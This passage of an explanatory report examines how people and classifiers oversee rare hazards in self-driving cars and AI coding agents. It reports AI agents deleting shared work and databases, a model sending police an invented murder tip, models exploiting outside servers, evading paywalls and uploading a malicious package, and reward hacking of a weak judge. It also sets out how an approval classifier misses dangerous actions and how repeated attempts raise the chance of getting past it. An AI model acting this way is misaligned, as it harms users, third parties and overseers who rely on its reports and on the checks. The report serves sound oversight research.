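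Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, keep most of the ratios at exactly 1 by having the surrounding cars drive normally almost all the time. One of these cars may do something dangerous, such as cutting in, only at critical moments, and a neural network sets the probability that it does. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, but most of the training data contains no danger and only adds noise. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the harmless moments and join the critical ones into a shorter sequence. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

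The method reduced the number of tests by the following factors:

| Setting | Tests with normal traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway track, with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |

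All of these figures are for estimating the crash rate to within 30%. On the 400-metre highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the testing needed by a factor of only 2,100. Reaching this precision took about 290 crashes with trained traffic, when about 30 would have been enough with normal traffic, because some of the crashes in trained traffic counted for much more than others in the estimate.

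The estimates also depend on how accurately the simulation represents ordinary drivers. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so their crash rates do not include failures caused by fog or a dirty sensor.

The 2026 study of Autoware applied this approach to a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. Liu and colleagues first checked the simulation against Michigan's crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about a thousand times as often as human drivers. At that rate, ordinary simulated traffic would have produced 30 crashes in 10,000 miles, so an accelerated test was hardly necessary. A car as safe as a human driver would have to drive about ten million miles to crash 30 times.

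The laps were more useful for finding faults that nobody had thought to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a path around it and then froze. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. But the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the test could not reveal hazards that its cameras would have missed, and a gate that relies on those cameras needs a separate test.

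### Rare outputs from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each partly at random, so the same question may get a million harmless answers and then a harmful one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this happens by altering a copy of the model until it often gives harmful answers. They then weight each of the copy's answers by how likely the original model was to write it.

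The researchers tested their method on the appearance of certain tokens, which they chose because they could reliably calculate the true probability. For tokens with a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the work of altering the copy. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and were much weaker than the models that run current agents. With the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the truth, which is imprecise but could be enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million.

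Such a copy may find one easy way to produce the rare event and overlook others, which makes the estimate too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the mismatch between the copy and the original model by letting an unsafe copy write only the beginning of an answer before the original takes over. Yang and colleagues report that a related method by Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling for harmful outputs with a probability of around one in 10,000, but it required existing examples of the harmful output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by sampling from the original and devoting more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

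Another approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each question in a sample is to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the sample grows, which lets them forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many questions. This works only if the later questions resemble the earlier ones.

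### A test full of hazards changes the supervisor

Importance sampling assumes that a system responds to a scene the same way whether hazards are common or rare. This is reasonable for a car whose software does not change during the test, but it fails for people, who miss more hazards when hazards are rare. The weights can correct for how often a scene occurs, but not for a supervisor being more prepared to recognise a hazard after just seeing ten others.

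The error can be large. Suppose a tester measures supervisors at 50% prevalence and finds that they miss 18% of hazards, as the dashcam participants did. With the gate and staffing from the opening example, the whole system would appear to catch 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.82, or 81% of hazards. If supervisors miss 57% in operation, as another dashcam group did at 1% prevalence, the system catches only 43%. More trials at 50% prevalence would make the 81% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

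A test with many hazards is still useful for rejecting a design. If supervisors miss 30% of hazards when half the calls are real, they are unlikely to do better when only one in a hundred is. A good score on such a test is much weaker evidence that the design will work when hazards are rare.

A tester could also measure miss rates at several prevalences and extrapolate to lower ones. In the final dashcam experiment, people missed 37% of hazards at a prevalence of 10% and 57% at 1%. If the hit rate, converted to standard deviations as in signal detection theory, fell by the same amount with the next tenfold drop in prevalence, people would miss about 75% of hazards at 0.1%. But a straight line fits any two points, so the tester would need at least one measurement at a much lower prevalence to check the forecast.

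Surprise is even harder to reproduce, because a driver who has been through one staged emergency in a simulator expects another. If each driver can be surprised only once, testing responses to 300 unexpected hazards requires 300 drivers.

### What each kind of test can show

The experiments on rare hazards use very different materials:

| Testbed | How common hazards are | Realism | Does a real person take part? | What a good result can show |
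|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade games with chosen catastrophes | One moment in 166 for a beginner at Pong, about one in 100,000 later | Low, with simple images and partly artificial dangers | Yes, until a blocker takes over | A blocker can stop a known type of catastrophe |
| Driving simulators | As common as the tester likes | Moderate, with no risk of injury | Sometimes, but a program often replaces the supervisor | One method of learning or calling for help works better than another |
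| Traffic reconstructed from road sensors | Set by the simulated traffic, and limited to merges | Realistic traffic volumes, simulated drivers | No | A team of a given size could answer the calls |
| Dashcam clips | 1% to 50% of clips | Real roads, but no driving and only a third of a second to look | Yes | Rarity changes what people report |
| Recorded sessions of AI agents | Unknown, though 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible | Real work | Only as a reviewer afterwards | A gate flags the hazards that reviewers can recognise |

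In these tests, when hazards are as rare as one moment in 10,000, as in a late stage of Pong, a program supervises instead of a person.

Recorded agent sessions pose an additional problem because nobody knows how many hazards they contain. If a gate flags 50 sessions and reviewers confirm 40, the tester knows the share of false alarms but not the number of misses. The tester can solve this by planting known hazards in the records and counting how many the gate misses, if the planted hazards resemble real ones. This test would still not show whether a supervisor could have stopped the agent in time.

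The closest thing to a full test is to plant simulated hazards among a working team's live calls. For example, the 14 supervisors who answer 600 calls an hour might get one real hazard per thousand calls. If the operator adds one simulated hazard per hundred calls, it can test the team on 300 of them in 50 hours, but hazards are then 11 times as common as usual, and the supervisors will probably miss a smaller share of them. If it adds one per thousand calls, hazards are only twice as common as usual, but the same test takes 500 hours, or three weeks of round-the-clock operation.

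A three-week test is feasible, and 300 planted hazards would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about five percentage points, but only as an average for the whole team. Filling 14 positions day and night takes about 59 employees, so each would see only about five of the hazards, too few to tell a good supervisor from a mediocre one.

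## What happens when people oversee AI agents that work for hours?

A coding agent that spends an afternoon tidying up a software project may take several hundred actions. Almost all of them, such as reading files, editing them and running tests, are harmless, but one command might delete work that its user's colleagues still need. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents have deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database.

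A dangerous command may be identical to a safe one, whereas most drivers can recognise a dangerous merge. Suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent deletes the job with the most similar name. The command is right if that job belongs to the user but harmful if it belongs to somebody else. A supervisor has to judge both what the command will do and whether the user wanted it.

### Permission prompts

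Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to the March article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic attributes these high approval rates to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

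The approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of commands. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of that half had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

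Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands, so they evidently read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

### People and a classifier judge the same commands

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts is *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. To compare it with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

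The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
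| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their judgement had been unrelated to the classifier's, so they were less likely to catch a dangerous command when the classifier had also missed it. If both had checked every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

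The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The cause could be a vigilance decrement, a low prevalence effect or both. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline.

Even early in a session, the testers did much worse than the dashcam participants, who caught 43% of hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard. The dashcam participants only had to look for hazards, while the testers had a program to finish and every prompt held up their work. If the supervisors in the opening example caught 13.6% of the hazards they were called about, the whole system would catch 13% of hazards instead of 69%.

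### How the classifier decides

Claude Code allows many actions without running the classifier, such as reading and searching files, or editing files inside the project, where the user can undo changes through the version history. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. In March, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

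A first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage looks at the same information again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

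| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions allowed | Artificial leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real examples, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The examples are also limited to actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged, so they leave out any danger that nobody noticed.

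The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier. However, without the results, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

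In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it may treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

When the classifier blocks an action, it normally gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If it is running without a user, it stops instead.

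False alarms are much less of a problem in this arrangement than for a human supervisor. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the opening example. In a million actions, at the March error rates, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only one block in 49 would be justified. A person who received all these alarms would probably learn to ignore them, but an agent can try something else. It would take about 5,000 actions for a harmless session to accumulate 20 false blocks and bring in the user.

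The same rule gives a persistent agent several chances. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts independently, it would miss at least one attempt 43% of the time when an agent tried three dangerous routes to the same end. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier will tend to classify similar commands the same way, and a blocked agent usually finds a safe route.

### How far to trust the comparison

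The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the comparison with people, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The nearest figure is the 0.4% from March, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. At one customer, the payroll-software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, so the classifier does not seem to stop work constantly.

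Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code was not theirs and nothing could break. A programmer protecting their own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

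The classifier, too, may catch planted commands more often than real ones. It caught 89% of the clearly dangerous planted commands in August, compared with 83% of the real ones in March, although the versions of the classifier differed.

Evidence from real use points the same way as the experiment but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags attempts that the classifier has blocked, the flagged auto-mode sessions will include more near misses, which will make the share with real harm look smaller.

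The classifier and the agent are also both Claude models, so they may share blind spots. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the classifier may do the same. Two outside tests mostly address other dangers. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, in a test that included some attacks Anthropic had never seen. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches honest mistakes.

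Trajectory Labs, another testing company, ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which an attacker had hidden instructions in text that the agent read. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without the classifier, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent.

Using different developers' models for the agent and the classifier can reduce shared blind spots. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. This setup tests Anthropic's rules and instructions, but not the classifier model that Anthropic's customers use.

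These doubts have not slowed adoption. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default.

### Active supervisors who miss the defect

Users also have to judge an agent's finished work, where knowing what to check is a bigger difficulty than paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a test that participants could see in two, and in the other two passed the supplied tests but contained a *silent defect*. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

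Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Rarity cannot explain the misses, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible one. Nor were the participants idle. The table shows how far they got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
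| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The overseers fixed two more defects without a targeted check. When they missed a defect, it was most often because they had checked something, but nothing relevant to that defect. In one task, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

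Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of success. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 failed tasks that had a rating. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing. A manager who measured diligence by clicks and keystrokes would therefore overlook useful work such as reading and thinking.

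Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Feedback seems to have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

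A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The overall success rate is also uncertain, because success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

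### Errors that begin long before the dangerous action

In longer work, a mistake may happen long before it causes visible trouble. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

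Wang and colleagues did not have human annotators check these judgements, though in 59% of the runs they could compare, Claude placed the error within one step of the decisive mistake people had identified. The agents worked on questions and programming tasks in isolated environments, so none of the runs damaged a shared system.

These results suggest a weakness in approving one command at a time. Suppose an agent wrongly decides early on that a folder contains only temporary files, and an hour later asks to delete it. The user can still prevent the harm by refusing, but the prompt shows only the deletion. To make a good decision, the user would also need to see the observation that contradicts the agent's belief.

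*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a review system that presents such evidence and unclear choices when a decision is needed. In one of its five test cases, the agent had to choose the "best-performing" setting for a classifier. One setting was right 70% of the time and found every target case, while the other was right 80% of the time but found only a third of them. The instructions did not say which measure mattered more, and the review system made that choice an explicit decision. The researchers ran each case only once with the system and once without it, so the results are mainly illustrative.

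### How much work a person has to review

An operator can save reviewers' time by sending them only the work that the agent is likely to have got wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review this takes by giving 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system rated its confidence in each answer. Answers with confidence below a threshold went to a human reviewer, and the rest were accepted automatically.

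If a share *q* of the answers goes to review, the agent is right on a share *s* of the others, and reviewers are right on a share *h*, then the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = (1-q)\,s + q\,h$$

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Working backwards through the formula gives an accuracy of about 84% for Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers and 78% for GPT-5.4's.

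Neither model's confidence was a very good guide to whether its answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. How much people have to review also depends on which confidence thresholds are available. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every answer to a person.

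No human reviewed any of these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still have met the target at the same level of review, but GPT-5.4 would not, because it needed reviewer accuracy of at least 80.5%. Such an assumption can be optimistic, as the testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands show, although reviewing a medical record differs from clicking through prompts.

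Both models were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, so the result may not apply to agents whose serious mistakes are rare.

### A false tip to the police

People can also miss a hazard because nobody reviews the agent's actions until long afterwards. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about the murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page did not describe the killer.

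Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report of 9 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Like a list of dangerous road locations, a list of forbidden actions covers only what somebody thought of. A ban on all forms would have stopped the tip, but it would also have blocked harmless actions such as typing a word into a search box.

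CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the police system had flagged it as spam and nobody investigated it. If detectives had believed it, they could have followed a false lead for weeks before anyone told them it was false.

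The same report describes Claude models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data available only for a fee. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Automatic review had already found a different set of incidents, also after they happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes four cases in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and thought them unlikely in ordinary use. People would have needed about 2,000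 working years to read all 481 million transcripts at half a minute each.

Anthropic then began doing some of this checking before the model acts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have stopped the false tip, because that model was supposed to have internet access and used the form in the ordinary way.

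### Better supervisors or more automatic review?

The August comparison strongly supports automatic review of routine commands. If ordinary users stop only about one dangerous command in seven, replacing their approval prompts with a classifier loses little protection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws a different lesson from approval fatigue, arguing that developers have designed agents around what the agents need and left users without the tools to supervise them well. As people rely more on agents, they also get less practice at the skills that supervision requires.

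Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers may use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. A tired supervisor tends to approve whatever reads smoothly, so the next version of the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. This effect has not been observed, but when users approve 97% of prompts, an approval is already poor evidence that an action was good.

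They propose that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a group of related actions together instead of one command at a time. An organisation could rotate people between tasks and choose reviewers who do not benefit when the work is approved. It could also plant known errors and give a break or more training to anyone who misses them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind, and 86% of the testers missed the error.

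The proposals draw on earlier research into automation, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on agents. Some have obvious drawbacks. Planting errors and timing reviews amount to workplace surveillance, and people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer. A separate reviewer is practical for changes to a bank's payment system but not for every command that a programmer's agent runs.

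Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Python experiment partly supports them, since participants with more experience of agents were no better at finding silent defects. But participants improved within a single session once they had seen their failures, so the right kind of practice may help more than exposure alone.

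In practice, Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic disagree less than it first appears. Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks for whatever needs no human judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still lets users review plans, and brings them back in when the classifier keeps blocking an agent. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended running it in isolated environments, so that a harmful command that the classifier missed could do less damage.

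It is harder to know how well people will answer the few calls that remain. A user of auto mode may return after two hours to find that the classifier has blocked the agent three times in a row. A real danger is much more likely then than at an ordinary prompt, which should make the user more alert. But the user has not followed the work and may not understand what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic's testers answered a stream of routine prompts during work they were following, so their 13.6% figure is a poor guide to how people would handle such a call.

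## Which lessons from driving carry over to scalable oversight in general?

A user who returns to a blocked agent after two hours has a harder job than a remote driver who takes over a merge. A car's route shows in advance where it will merge, an ordinary driver can see when a merge is going wrong, and braking or steering at that moment usually prevents a crash. Hickert and colleagues suggest that their approach could also work in warehouses, ports, airports, satellite orbits and disaster response. In most of these, machines move through physical space, so an engineer can calculate where they could be a few seconds later. Many AI systems act through text and code, where each of these three advantages of driving is only sometimes present.

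### Foreseeing, recognising and preventing harm

An AI company knows in advance when it will start a large training run, let its staff use a new model, or release the model to the public. Bodkin and colleagues list these among the stages that need approval. A reviewer can prepare for them, just as an operator can book a supervisor for a merge.

Nobody has such a list for the conversations in which a chatbot does harm. Schwettmann's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, about work at the research organisation Transluce, described a model that advised a simulated user with anxiety and depression to injure themselves. The researchers found this case by training another model to search for situations that bring out a given behaviour. The behaviour was so rare that the searching model seldom succeeded and had little to learn from, so the researchers had to devise a reward for getting closer.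 Even a successful search doesn't show how often real users get into such a situation.

An agent's permissions can rule out some hazards, much as reachability does for cars. An agent without network access cannot leak data, just as a car that is too far away cannot reach the merge point. But an agent that can run any command on a computer with internet access could do so many things that a similar rule would call a person for almost every action. Manheim and Homewood argue that engineers cannot design controls to limit a system's failures without constraining what it can do.

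Whether a person can recognise the danger depends on the task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. That answer was correct for 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for agents, 61.0% of questions from SHADE-Arena, which tests sabotage detection, and 46.9% of questions from Liar's Bench, which tests lie detection. The participants were online workers, and the researchers chose datasets on which AI models also struggled, so experts with typical cases might do better.

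Software has an advantage over cars in preventing harm because an agent can wait. An agent that is about to delete a database can stay idle until its user returns from lunch, which a car five seconds from a merge cannot do. This advantage disappears if the alert comes after the action has started. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar accident, which the developer blamed on Claude Code.

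The supervisors in Coventry took 13 seconds to respond. At that speed, a person alerted at the first deletion would have been too late to save the database, but could have saved about 42,000 of the files if the agent deleted them at a steady rate. Other harm can no longer be avoided by the time anyone notices it. If an agent has already sent a password to an attacker, blocking its next action does not get the password back.

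### Rewarding only some steps

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed rationing human attention during training, much as a gate rations it during operation. In their *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the agent has to do well on every attempt, scored or not. It could learn from the scored attempts alone, but very slowly.

To learn faster, the agent can look for easier-to-obtain signals that predict the score. Amodei and colleagues' office-cleaning robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the user's answer. It also has to learn when these signals are unreliable. Amodei and colleagues thought this could encourage honesty. Because real scores are so scarce, the robot needs the user's reaction to help predict them, and hiding a mess under the rug makes that reaction less reliable.

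"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a first experiment in which an agent sees the reward on a random 10% of its attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, to test whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward every time. An agent that chooses when to ask for the reward might pick the frames of Space Invaders in which enemy ships explode, and work out the scoring from a few such requests.

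Choosing those frames resembles choosing when to call a supervisor. Most moments are not worth a person's time, and a program has to predict which ones are before the person has looked. A novelty score like ThriftyDAgger's could be used for both. But asking a trainer is most useful when the answer is uncertain, whereas calling a supervisor helps most if harm is likely and a person could prevent it. An unfamiliar but harmless road sign may be worth asking a trainer about, but it does not justify an emergency call. If the software is certain that the car is about to hit a wall, the car needs help immediately, even though a trainer's answer would add nothing.

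An agent can also make up for skipped scores by training for longer, whereas watching more merges later does not undo a crash.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains more precisely when such gaps are tolerable. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, and what counts is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. When circumstances change, the system may do badly until the developers retrain it on the new cases, but its mistakes do little harm. Christiano calls the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes", where the stakes are high because a single act can do irreversible damage.

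His formal version compares the system with an *aligned* one, which does what people want. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before the system can learn from a decision (measured in further decisions), and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, up to a constant factor, below

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose a bad email from an automated assistant costs at most $1, and the delay is 100 emails. Ignoring the constant, the limit over a million emails is 1 × 100 × 1,000, or $100,000, which is ten cents per email. Over 100 million emails, the limit falls to one cent per email. If a single decision could cost a billion dollars, the limit over a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection.

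Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. The argument also assumes that developers have a good way to score decisions.

Random checks work well when the stakes are low. If 5% of a million emails are rude, a reviewer who reads a random 10,000 will find about 500 rude ones, enough to measure the problem and retrain the assistant. But if exactly one of a million actions would destroy a company's only copy of its records, a reviewer who checks a random 90% of the actions before they are taken still leaves a 10% chance of losing the records, which retraining cannot restore.

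The harm an action can do depends on the circumstances as well as the action itself. With a recent backup, deleting a database may set a business back an afternoon's work instead of ruining it. Making an action reversible can be easier than detecting every dangerous use of it, and random checks then become useful again. Amodei and colleagues note that engineers often hard-code rules against catastrophic behaviour where mistakes cannot be reversed, as with a robot helicopter that may crash.

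### When the supervisor cannot tell

Even if a gate always called a person in at the right moment, the person might not understand what they were seeing. Extra time does not always solve this. In Shi and colleagues' data, substantially longer answering times did not consistently come with greater accuracy.

The system may also learn to produce work that looks right even when it is wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. As training continued, the judge approved more answers while fewer of them were correct. This problem did not arise in the staffing studies because the merging cars were not learning to make bad merges look safe.

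*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to help a judge find errors they could not find alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, or one criticises the other's answer, and the judge decides who is right. Kenton and colleagues trained their model to play both roles, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise won almost every time by writing at length.

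*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked participants which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject was true. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate therefore helped, but people still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

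Results with AI models as judges were mixed, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Debate improved the AI judges' decisions in three of the paper's five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique helped as much as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on debate.

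Giving people AI assistance can make them less accurate when the AI is wrong, which is when an overseer is most useful. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 questions. People without help answered about 127 of those correctly, while people who saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet answered only about 70 correctly. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, because people with suggestions were right more often when Sonnet was right. Shi and colleagues did not confirm that they had assigned people to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

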